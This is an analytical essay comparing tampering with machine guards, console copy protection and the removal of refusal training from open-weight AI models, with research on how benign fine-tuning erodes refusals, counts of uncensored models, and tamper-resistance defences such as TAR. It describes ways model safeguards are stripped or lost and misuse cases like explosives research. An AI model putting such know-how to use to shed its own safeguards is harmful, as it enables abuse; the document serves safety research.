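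For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected estimates from about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. They did the study for the predecessor of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory insurers for workplace injuries. The experts' answers implied that operators bypassed 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time.

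Accounts of the study differ on what the 37% refers to. The press release that DGUV hosts applies it to all stationary industrial machines, whereas DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) gives "over a third" of the safeguards on metalworking machines. If every machine had four guards and operators defeated one on each, 100% of the machines would have a defeated guard, but only 25% of the guards would be defeated.

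Most of the machines with defeated guards were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety rules, so old equipment was not the cause. In some cases the supplier had explained how to defeat the guard and provided the tools.

DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* describes a second survey, which DGUV's research institute ran between 2020 and 2022. The institute recruited 839 people, mostly safety specialists, at trade fairs and seminars and through magazines and social media. On average, they estimated that workers defeated a safeguard on 27.2% of the machines in their companies. They estimated that workers restored it after a particular task on 17.2% and left it defeated on the other 10%. Leaving it defeated is more dangerous because the next person at the machine may not know.

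Defeating guards may have become less common since the first study, but the two surveys can't show that because they covered different industries and recruited people differently. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the first study, the later estimate was 29.6%. Of the respondents, 57% thought operators defeated guards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, and 19% thought they did so on more.

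Both percentages are survey respondents' opinions, and individual answers varied widely. The estimates could be too low, because a safety specialist walking through a workshop will miss a guard that someone defeated for ten minutes and then restored. They could also be too high, because people who have seen a lot of tampering are more likely to answer a survey about it. The 200 machines that Apfeld and colleagues examined don't provide a better estimate, because the researchers were documenting cases of tampering, not sampling machines at random. Comparisons within the later survey are probably more reliable than its overall rate, since the same biases should affect both sides of each comparison.

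### Supervisors who look away

About half of the respondents (50.8%) knew of a case in which a supervisor was aware of a defeated safeguard. Only 17% could rule this out. DGUV treats such awareness as tolerance and compares companies with and without it.

| Estimate by respondents | Supervisors tolerated a defeat | Supervisors did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
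| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies that had an accident because of one | 36.8% | 17.9% |

A supervisor who tolerates a bypass reduces the expected penalty pF to almost nothing. He may also benefit from the bypass, since his department produces more when nobody stops to open and close gates.

Some of this link would appear even if supervisors had no influence, because a supervisor is more likely to come across a defeated guard in a company where more machines have one. Company size also complicates the comparison. Respondents put the share of machines with a defeated safeguard at 37.1% in companies with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 23.1% in large companies. Supervisors in the small companies were also more likely to know about the defeated safeguards. Small companies may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer safety staff.

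The figures for permanent defeats are harder to dismiss. Permanent defeats almost double where supervisors are tolerant, whereas temporary defeats rise only from 17.2% to 22.1% of machines. A supervisor can see a permanently defeated guard every day, so the defeat usually lasts only if he allows it.

According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. Stefan Otto, a machine safety expert at DGUV's institute, said that superiors are the best protection as long as some workplaces lack guards that are both easy to use and hard to defeat. Two-thirds of survey respondents thought a clear stand by management was particularly effective, and 72% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can distinguish a person from a machine.

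### When guards get in the way

When asked which tasks most often led people to defeat a guard, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52% named setting up the machine, and 51% named repairs. In all three tasks, the worker usually needs to see the machine move, but a guard that stops the machine when opened prevents this. DGUV notes that many machines with defeated guards have no safe way for workers to intervene by hand.

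The type of guard also made a difference. Of the respondents, 45% said that workers often or constantly defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 15% said so of light barriers, pressure mats and two-hand controls, which DGUV says workers generally find less disruptive. A door switch may also be easier to fool than a light barrier, so the difference could come from C as well as B.

### Measuring the incentive

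DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) starts from a simple rule: workers generally leave a safeguard alone if it does not hinder their work, because they would gain nothing by defeating it. The institute turned this into an assessment method, now available as a web application. According to DGUV's *MaSeM*, the method became part of ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a brochure from a manufacturer of safety equipment, reproduces the form and the decisions that follow from it:

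1. List every task on the machine, from setting up and machining to removing metal chips, changing the workpiece and finding faults.
2. For each task, note which operating modes permit it, such as automatic running, setup, test run or service.
3. Ask whether a worker can do the task in one of those modes without defeating the guard.
4. Rate how much easier the task would be without the guard. The assessor enters none, minor or substantial for each possible benefit, including speed, convenience, precision, visibility and fewer interruptions.
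5. Where there is an incentive, redesign the machine or add an operating mode that removes or reduces it. If that is impossible, make the interlock harder to defeat, for example by hiding the switch or using a coded actuator.

A "no" at the third step means that the worker has to defeat the guard to do his job. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012) recalls at least two occasions when he had to review machines made unusable by their own protective devices.

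The last step puts B before C. The standard's wording has moved in the same direction. ISO (2013) titled the relevant chapter "Design to minimize defeat possibilities", and the draft of the next edition, ISO (2021), changed this to minimising the "motivation to defeat".

DGUV recommends that people who know how to operate the machine do the assessment. They can do it during design, before delivery or once the machine is in use.

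### One conveyor, three tasks

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* tested a longer version of the form with safety staff at four companies. This version lists 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard, including weak management, ignorance of the danger, and the guard's effect on the work. One company applied it to a discharge conveyor inside an enclosure, with an interlock key in the control panel.

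| Task on the conveyor | Incentives recorded | Estimated probability of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a jam | 45 | High |
| Preventive maintenance | 28 | Moderate |
| Weekly cleaning | 22 | Moderate |

The enclosure and the key are the same in all three rows. Jams differ from the other two tasks mainly in time pressure. The assessors recorded only for jams that the safeguard was time-consuming and disturbed production, and that workers had to remove fallen products quickly. Someone who cleans the conveyor once a week has little reason to mind stopping it.

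Suppose, with invented numbers, that the belt jams six times a shift. Stopping it, opening the enclosure, clearing the jam and restarting takes five minutes, while reaching in past a defeated interlock takes one. Defeating the interlock then saves 24 minutes a shift, or 88 hours over a year of 220 shifts. An engineer could add a mode that runs the belt at quarter speed with the enclosure open, but only while the worker holds down a button. If clearing a jam in this mode takes a minute and a half, defeating the interlock saves only three minutes a shift, or 11 hours a year. The engineer could also find out why the belt jams so often.

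An open-enclosure mode needs its own limits, or workers could use it all day. Pilz sells a selector that controls who may choose each mode, so a company can reserve the open-enclosure mode for trained staff.

Across the four companies, the assessors rated 46 combinations of task and safeguard. They judged a bypass highly likely for seven, significantly likely for 13, moderately likely for 24 and unlikely for two. They found the tool useful, and one commented that the incentives could vary enormously between activities. These differences help a company decide which guards to redesign first.

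The ratings were still subjective, and volunteers from four companies are a small sample. For preventive maintenance on the conveyor, the assessors rated a bypass only moderately likely, even though they recorded that workers had to remove the safeguard to do some of the work. The researchers also asked whether the tool seemed useful and accurate, but the answers are much weaker evidence than a count of defeated guards before and after a redesign would be. The reasoning behind the method is sound and the surveys are consistent with it, but there is no good measurement of how much tampering it prevents.

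### One lock against everyone

Console makers can similarly strengthen a lock or give people less reason to attack it. They often sell the hardware below cost and make their money on games, so they want to stop people from playing copied games or buying the console for some other purpose.

Microsoft's first Xbox, launched in 2001, was essentially a cheap PC. Steil (2005) explains in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that Microsoft wanted to stop people from running the free operating system Linux, running hobbyists' own programs (homebrew), and playing copied games. It used a single security system against all three. That was simpler to build, but it meant that Linux enthusiasts, hobby programmers and pirates, who had little else in common, all needed to break the same system, and each group could use what the others discovered.

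They included very capable people such as Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, who used the university's hardware laboratory to extract the console's secret startup code. Sellers then offered modchips, small circuit boards that disabled the protection. Early modchips needed 31 soldered wires and later ones only nine, which lowered C for everyone afterwards.

Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, a competitor of the Xbox, so Linux enthusiasts had no reason to attack it. Steil thinks the PlayStation 2 was hacked later as a result. The Xbox was the first of that generation's three main consoles to be hacked. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux project, so he knew the attackers' motives firsthand, but he may have overrated his group's importance. He also accepts that the Xbox may have been hacked first simply because its security was the weakest. One of its central checks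 did nothing because Microsoft had used a cipher unsuited to the purpose.

### What the people who modified it wanted

In spring 2005, Schulz and Wagner surveyed people who had modified the original Xbox, through two websites, one devoted to Linux (*Outlaw Community Innovations*, 2008). Of the 2,256 responses, about 20% came from "innovators", who had written unauthorised software, and the rest from "adopters", who only used it.

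Nearly all respondents (94.6%) had installed a media player that hobbyists had written for the console, and 36% had installed Linux. Microsoft could have permitted both without allowing pirated games. But 66% of adopters and 58% of innovators also said that playing pirated games was an important reason for modifying the console, and an approved way to run hobbyist software would not have removed that reason. On average, respondents owned about 53 games, of which only 13 were originals.

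It might still have affected who worked on the lock. Of the innovators, 22%, or about 4% of all respondents, had developed tools for breaking the security system. The other 96% depended on that group and on people outside the survey. Innovators cared somewhat less than adopters about piracy and more about the fun of hacking, which 78% of innovators called an important reason. A company can offer such people an approved place to write software, but some will keep attacking the lock because they enjoy it.

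The websites attracted enthusiasts, so these percentages don't describe everyone with a modified Xbox. People who paid a shop to fit a modchip and never visited a forum were probably more interested in free games.

### The Xbox One

Owners of Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, could pay $19 to switch the console to an official developer mode and install their own programs, including emulators, which run games written for older consoles. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that this removed much of the motive for breaking the console's protection. Microsoft later restricted emulators, apparently after pressure from Nintendo, but by then many of the people who might have attacked the console had lost interest.

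The console's security was also much better. According to Microsoft's *Portrait of Tony Chen*, Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011. He described the design in talks in 2019. The abstract of one, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), states that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. The team therefore treated the owner as the attacker. It trusted only the main processor, because an owner could tamper with the hard drive, the memory and every connection between the chips.

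Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). If each owner had to pay that much, the attack would benefit only those who would otherwise have bought more than ten games. The designers did not try to stop an attacker with a semiconductor laboratory.

By this standard, many owners of the first Xbox would have been tempted. The average respondent in Schulz and Wagner's survey had about 40 copied games, which would have cost $2,400 at $60 each. But most respondents would never have bought 40 games, so the copies were worth much less to them than that. The $600 also protects the console only if every owner has to pay it, and most wouldn't have to if the defeat could be copied.

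Microsoft therefore limited what a single break could yield. The console starts up in stages, and each stage's keys are available only while that stage needs them. The console also refuses to go back to older system software, so attackers can't reuse flaws that Microsoft has fixed. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes the layers as "disposable". Breaking one version of the system software does not let someone decrypt or run later updates and games, so attackers must repeat the effort of the first break, K, again and again.

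This safety net did not cover one small part of the design, a short startup program built permanently into the processor. Microsoft cannot replace that program on a console it has already sold.

### The break in March 2026

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to attack that program by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply. TechSpot called the attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) relays that it gives control of every layer of the software and lets the attacker decrypt games, and that Microsoft cannot patch it.

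The break came more than 12 years after the console's release. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, Gaasedelen needed custom hardware and from about 100,000 to millions of restarts, because each attempt had only a tiny chance of success. Anyone repeating it has to work on each console's circuitry. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* adds that the method works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

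People can share the explanation of the method, but anyone who uses it must repeat the physical work, so the attack is closer to defeating a machine guard than to cracking a PC game. The decrypted games are a partial exception because they are ordinary files that people can pass on, though they are of little use without something to run them. The attack also came too late to do much commercial damage.

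### Did anyone want to break it?

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* offers a simpler explanation for why the console went unhacked for so long. Microsoft released its own Xbox One games on Windows, and most of the other games were also available on PCs. Pirates could get them there, so few people thought hacking the console was worth months of work. On this view, attackers' lack of interest protected the console more than its technical defences did.

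Lack of interest probably explains part of it but can't explain all of it, because some people were interested. TweakTown mentions numerous failed attempts over the decade, and 3mdeb recounts Chen's description of a group that bought several Xboxes and scraped away the chip layer by layer to study its design.

The two explanations are also compatible, since both concern B. Developer mode gave hobbyists what they wanted, and PC versions did the same for pirates. Each removed a different group from the alliance that had formed against the first Xbox, and whoever was left faced a strong lock.

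We can't tell from the two Xboxes how much each factor contributed, because developer mode, the availability of games on PCs and the quality of the lock all changed between them. Steil's comparison with the PlayStation 2 helps a little, since people certainly wanted to pirate its games and official Linux support still seems to have kept one group of attackers away. But the PlayStation 3 also ran Linux, and the blog credits this with creating a community of researchers who were already probing the console's security for legitimate reasons. An approved route can therefore teach people how a system works and give them a place from which to attack it.

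### Approved routes for AI users

These cases suggest that giving legitimate users an approved route leaves fewer and less skilled people working on a bypass. Many people have good reasons to ask an AI model for help that it refuses to give. A security tester may need a working attack on her own company's software, and a toxicologist may need details about a poison. If the developer offers them no way to get this help, they have as much reason as a criminal to look for a bypass, and often more skill. Some developers already run access programmes for vetted users.

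How much an approved route achieves depends on whether a bypass can be copied. On a factory floor, each operator who no longer wants to defeat his guard leaves one more machine protected. When a bypass can be copied, an approved route mainly delays it, because others can use it once one person succeeds. Suppose each skilled person working on a bypass has a 1% chance of succeeding in any month, independently of the others.

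| Skilled people working on a bypass | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 months |
| 20 | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 50 months |

In this invented example, a route that satisfies 80 of the 100 people gains about four months, while one that satisfies 98 gains about four years. A modest programme may therefore achieve little, and a developer would need to satisfy nearly all of the capable people who have a legitimate purpose. The figures assume that everyone is equally skilled. The gain is larger if the most skilled people accept the approved route, and smaller if they are the ones who attack locks for fun.

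The approved route also has to be more convenient than the bypass. Developer mode cost $19, while breaking the console would have taken months. Once someone has published an uncensored copy of an open-weight model, the bypass is more convenient, and few people will fill in an application form for something they can download at once. An approved route should therefore help most before the first bypass appears, or on hosted models, where the developer can block a bypass after it spreads.

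The prediction would be weakened if security researchers with approved access kept publishing bypasses as often as before, or if models with a generous approved route lost their safeguards as quickly as similar models without one. It could also be tested if a developer withdrew such a route, because skilled users should then return to working on bypasses unless they have moved on to something else, as many potential Xbox One attackers did.

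## Removal of refusal training from open-weight models

Anyone who would rather not apply for approved access to an AI model can download an open-weight one whose refusals someone has already removed.

### What refusal training leaves in place

During pretraining, a model acquires most of its knowledge and learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal training teaches it to refuse the requests it can already recognise as harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a routing problem, in which the training directs harmful requests towards a refusal and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

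Researchers took a model that refused every harmful request in a standard test and fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. It then answered about 60% of those harmful requests. A model computes each word in a series of layers, and the researchers measured the signals for refusing and complying at each layer. The signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. Fine-tuning the model on ten new examples of refusals brought the harmful answers back to zero. Ten examples could hardly teach a model what counts as harmful, so it had probably kept that ability. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take sound as input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusals but not the detection of harm.

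A modest further change to an open-weight model's weights can remove its refusals. Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the model loses little of its general ability. Similarly, unplugging a car's seat-belt interlock did not harm the engine.

Removal is seldom complete. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80% of them on average, while five unmodified models complied with 19%. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used different models and requests and measured 69% compliance for modified models and 23% for unmodified ones. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers. In 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 41% of the entries are models with three to eight billion parameters. Models of this size fit on a home computer but contain much less knowledge than the leading hosted models,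 so they may give poor instructions even when they no longer refuse.

### Refusals lost by accident

A developer can weaken a model's refusals by teaching it something unrelated, whereas an unrelated change to a machine, such as repainting it, does not disable its guard. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed this effect in models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on common training data with no harmful content, and both models became more likely to answer harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples.

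Later studies found losses ranging from none to nearly total. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that a Llama model answered from 6% to 75%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell, from 69% to 55%, so the training had damaged more than its refusals. The effect on refusals is easier to isolate in a Qwen model, which went from answering 7% of harmful requests to answering 64%, while its test score fell only from 74% to 70%.

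Those results come from fine-tuning that adjusts every weight. Many developers use a lighter method that makes a more restricted change and needs less computing power. With that method, the Llama model answered 2% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples and 45% after 5,000. The 75% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a small company will see if it uses the lighter method with few examples.

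*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) used the lighter method on four models, with up to five subjects per model. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the model refused fewer harmful requests than before.

| Subject of the harmless training | Models tested | Fall in refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 to 6 |
| Medicine | 2 | 16 to 24 |
| Law | 2 | 28 to 36 |
| General instructions | 4 | 26 to 44 |
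| Computer code | 4 | 0.3 to 65 |

The range for computer code shows that the subject alone does not predict the loss. Mathematics looks safe in this table, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses after training on school mathematics problems. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three released medical models were less safe than the models they came from, while one was consistently safer.

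The loss is easy to overlook because the model still does its new job well. In one of Seth and colleagues' cases, a clinical assistant trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors scored about the same as before on medical questions but refused only 57.5% of harmful requests, down from 87%. A general safety test may also not reveal the problem. After another model was trained on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for harmful requests on such a test fell by only four percentage points. But when the researchers tried to provoke unfair lending decisions, 96% of its answers cited characteristics such as sex or religion, up from 67%.

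A single test run may also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the testing several times, which few small companies will do for a customer-service bot.

The developer here gains nothing from losing the refusals and may not know they are gone, so the inequality that describes a deliberate bypass doesn't apply, and neither a fine nor an approved route would make much difference. Testing would help more, because a developer who finds the problem can often repair it with little effort. But *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations reuse other people's fine-tuned models without repeating the safety training, so a loss that one developer overlooks can reach many others. Surveys of uncensored models will miss most of these cases, because they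 cover models whose makers advertise that the refusals are gone.

### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs, a security research company, searched the largest site that hosts open-weight models, using keywords that makers of uncensored models use, and went through the pages of 15 prolific producers. This yielded 17,727 candidates. GPT-5, an AI model, sorted them and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Most people need a repackaged copy because it is compressed to fit on an ordinary computer.

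No human checked the sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the classifier was wrong, so the totals are approximate. They can also include the same weights more than once, because they count entries on the site.

Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated the removal of refusal training. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Automation may not explain all of this growth. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, so the other 46% would still come to about 155 a month, well above 89. But some of those may also have come from the tool, because 10a Labs could not identify the method behind many originals.

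Two other studies counted models on the same site.

| Study | Data up to | Count | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 models | Includes models that never had refusal training |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 entries | Keywords included "roleplay", which need not mean that anyone removed refusals |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | One AI classifier, with no human check |

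Lin and colleagues used machine learning to infer whether models and training data were uncensored from their relationships to others whose status was known. They tested 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored and concluded that all 84 were. But they defined "uncensored" as lacking safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them. The most downloaded model they labelled uncensored, with about 20 million downloads, was a developer's ordinary release that had never had refusal training.

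About 75% of their models were compressed copies. Excluding those leaves 2,951, fairly close to the 3,471 originals 10a Labs counted. The agreement is partly coincidence, since the two studies cover different periods and use different definitions. Both still suggest that there are a few thousand distinct modified models, not the eleven thousand or more in the headline totals.

### Why there is no bypass rate

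We can't calculate a bypass rate because nobody knows how many people use open-weight models or how many of them use one with the refusals removed. Researchers could telephone drivers about the 1974 seat-belt interlock, and investigators could count sales of diesel delete tunes. But anyone can copy a free model, so there are no sales records to count and nobody has a list of users to survey.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. As Sokhansanj explains, the hosting site publishes totals for each entry, not for each user. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again every time a new machine starts, while a website can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used the host's internal records, which exclude duplicates and are more precise than the public figures but still count downloads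 rather than people.

The entries in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, though the site gave no figure for about a tenth of the entries. One popular ordinary model had 38.4 million. Uncensored models thus seem to make up a small part of all open-weight use, but we cannot say what percentage.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* scanned the internet for computers running a common program for local models and found 175,108 that outsiders could reach. At least 201 of them, or about 0.1%, gave the model standard written instructions to ignore its safeguards. This isn't a bypass rate either, because the scan detected instructions rather than altered weights and missed models kept private on home computers.

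### What people want from them

The evidence on motives comes from product descriptions, applications and anecdotes.

Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their 11,598 models for advertised uses. The most common was uncensored content in general (44%), followed by erotic role-play (30%). Only 4% advertised offensive cybersecurity, and 2% hateful or insulting speech. The researchers also identified 52 websites that ran uncensored models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and sold memberships from $19.99 a month. Its users had also created scenarios involving child sexual abuse.

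WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. In another case, a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted AI to make scam calls got advice on removing refusals. Security researchers also have uses for such models, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

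Some people who remove refusals object to the refusals themselves. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

Estimates of the share of applications with a harmful purpose differ widely. On a public code-sharing site, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. Its classifier labelled 25% explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud or similar purposes, and 75% ambiguous. By function, 37% were general chatbots, 16% processed documents and 16% were cybersecurity tools. Two security professionals reviewed 229 applications from the same site for Lin and colleagues and judged 14 (6%) malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling.

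The human reviewers probably judged any single application more reliably, but their sample was smaller and older. The two groups also meant different things by "malicious", so the true share of harmful applications could be near either figure. Neither figure measures the share of users with harmful aims, because one application may have ten users and another ten thousand.

### How the predictions hold up

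The copy-protection cases suggested that once one capable person removes a model's refusals, others will download the result instead of repeating the work. 10a Labs' data support this, with an average of 2.4 copies per original and about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals. Developers also seem to respond to convenience more than to supply. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. That growth began as models were becoming much easier to install, before automation increased their supply.

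The counts don't show whether refusals survive for days or months after a model's release. Microsoft's Phi models may also be an exception to the prediction. Their share of the entries in Sokhansanj's study fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He suggests that their refusals may be harder to remove, but people may equally have lost interest in the models, as they did in hacking the Xbox One.

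A takedown will probably leave existing copies in circulation, as happened with cracked games. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three busiest copiers disappeared from the hosting site, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs reports that copies of those models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Lin and colleagues provide firmer evidence that removing a model from one site would often leave it available elsewhere, because they found 33% of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites.

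The diesel cases suggested that a few specialists would supply many users, which is true of distribution but less true of removal. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and in Sokhansanj's data five accounts served 61% of recorded downloads. But more than a thousand producers removed refusal training, and 61% of them published only one uncensored model. Many of these producers look like the scattered hobbyists who would have counted against the prediction, though other people do rely on what they publish.

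The leading suppliers also differ from the diesel workshops in that most give their work away. One of the three busiest copiers compresses models of every kind, and uncensored ones make up only 6% of its output. One company, however, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer and sells access to it. Volunteers then made 73 copies of that model, which a seller of delete tunes would have tried to prevent.

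Automation seems so far to have created more regular suppliers. Of the producers who used the automated tool, 49% stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning. Automation could still weaken the suppliers' position, since users who can remove refusals themselves don't need a supplier.

Based on the diesel cases, we also expected people to defend removal by citing harmless requests that models had mistakenly refused. Users do complain about such refusals, but the tool developer who spoke to NPR argued mainly about who should control AI. One interview is weak evidence, but it suggests that making refusals more accurate would not satisfy everyone who objects to them.

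The interlock cases suggested that many people who bypass a safeguard would have no harmful aim. The large number of general chatbots and document tools fits this prediction, as does the small share of models advertised for hacking. But these figures cover only what developers built and don't measure how people used it.

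## Making safeguards in the weights harder to remove

Airbags lasted because drivers gain nothing by disabling them, whereas someone who removes a model's refusals gets the answers the model would have withheld. Researchers have tried to build protection deeper into the model. Some train it so that later fine-tuning fails to restore a harmful ability, and others keep dangerous material out of pretraining so that the model never acquires the ability.

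### Training against tampering

Before releasing a model, a developer can practise removing its safeguard and train the model to withstand each attempt. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeat a cycle up to 750 times. In each cycle, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The researchers then measure the copy's dangerous ability and adjust the original model's weights so that a similar attack would achieve less.

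Mathematically, they look for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, and E for the average over many such attackers, who use different training material.
- L_TR scores the dangerous ability that remains after the attack, using D_TR, a collection of text on the dangerous subject. A lower score is safer.
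- L_retain measures the damage to normal ability, using harmless text, D_retain. It adds the model's error in predicting the next word to the squared difference between its internal signals and those it had before this training.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal counts. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_retain to 1 and λ_TR to 3 or 4 when restricting dangerous knowledge.

Much depends on the choice of L_TR. The researchers got better results by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word than with the obvious choice of making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. Maximizing uncertainty eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps. When they maximized the error instead, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell quickly, so the attacker lost little time.

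They tested TAR on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons, where guessing would score 25%. The last column gives scores on other subjects.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best of four other methods, after tampering | TAR, after tampering | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
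|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR thus kept most of the dangerous knowledge out of reach, but it lowered scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. That loss would affect every user of the model, including the great majority who never ask about weapons.

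The biosecurity average of 35.2% also covers widely varying results. The model scored 30% or less after 18 of the 26 kinds of fine-tuning, but above 50% after six others, one of which brought it to 68%, almost the level of the unprotected model. The worst case matters more than the average because someone who wants the knowledge needs only one method that works. Casper and colleagues note that defences which withstand one kind of modification have often failed against others.

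TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also weakened its main claim before publication. The abstract of the 2024 preprint said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands" of fine-tuning steps, and the preprint described attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published abstract says "hundreds", and the attacks in that version typically stop at 500 steps. The lower figure agrees better with other people's tests. Casper and colleagues write that researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result confirmed by outsiders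 is several hundred steps.

### Tests by other researchers

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used *TamperBench*, a set of standard tests for comparing defences, to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. For each combination they searched for the most damaging settings, but counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score for general ability. They then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing one. They pushed every model above 0.74.

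TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, before any tampering, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full range of tampering while keeping the model useful.

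In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) reached a similar conclusion about TAR by a different method. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps. Every 100 steps, they measured each model's safety as its error rate on questions about dangerous biology and multiplied this by its general ability. They then combined the products over the whole run. A model that stays safe for 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that fails after 50, and a model that is safe only because it has lost its general ability scores badly. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, while a similar Llama model with no special defence scored 0.316.

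The TAR model got about 92% of the dangerous questions wrong over the run. Random guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and its ignorance of biology only partly explains the errors.

In these tests the defences do better against mild tampering. Hossain and colleagues tried a milder version, limited to 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this situation, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 and another's from 0.56 to 0.41. A company is in roughly this position when it fine-tunes a model on customer data that contains a few bad examples. Tamper resistance may therefore be more useful for preventing the accidental loss of refusals than for stopping people who want to remove them.

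Newer defences prepare the model for longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces one called PATCHER. Simulating a long attack in every training cycle would take too much computation. Instead, the researchers simulate one attack of 300 steps, record the total change it makes to the weights, and reuse that change for the next 1,000 training steps. They train the model to give safe answers both with and without the change.

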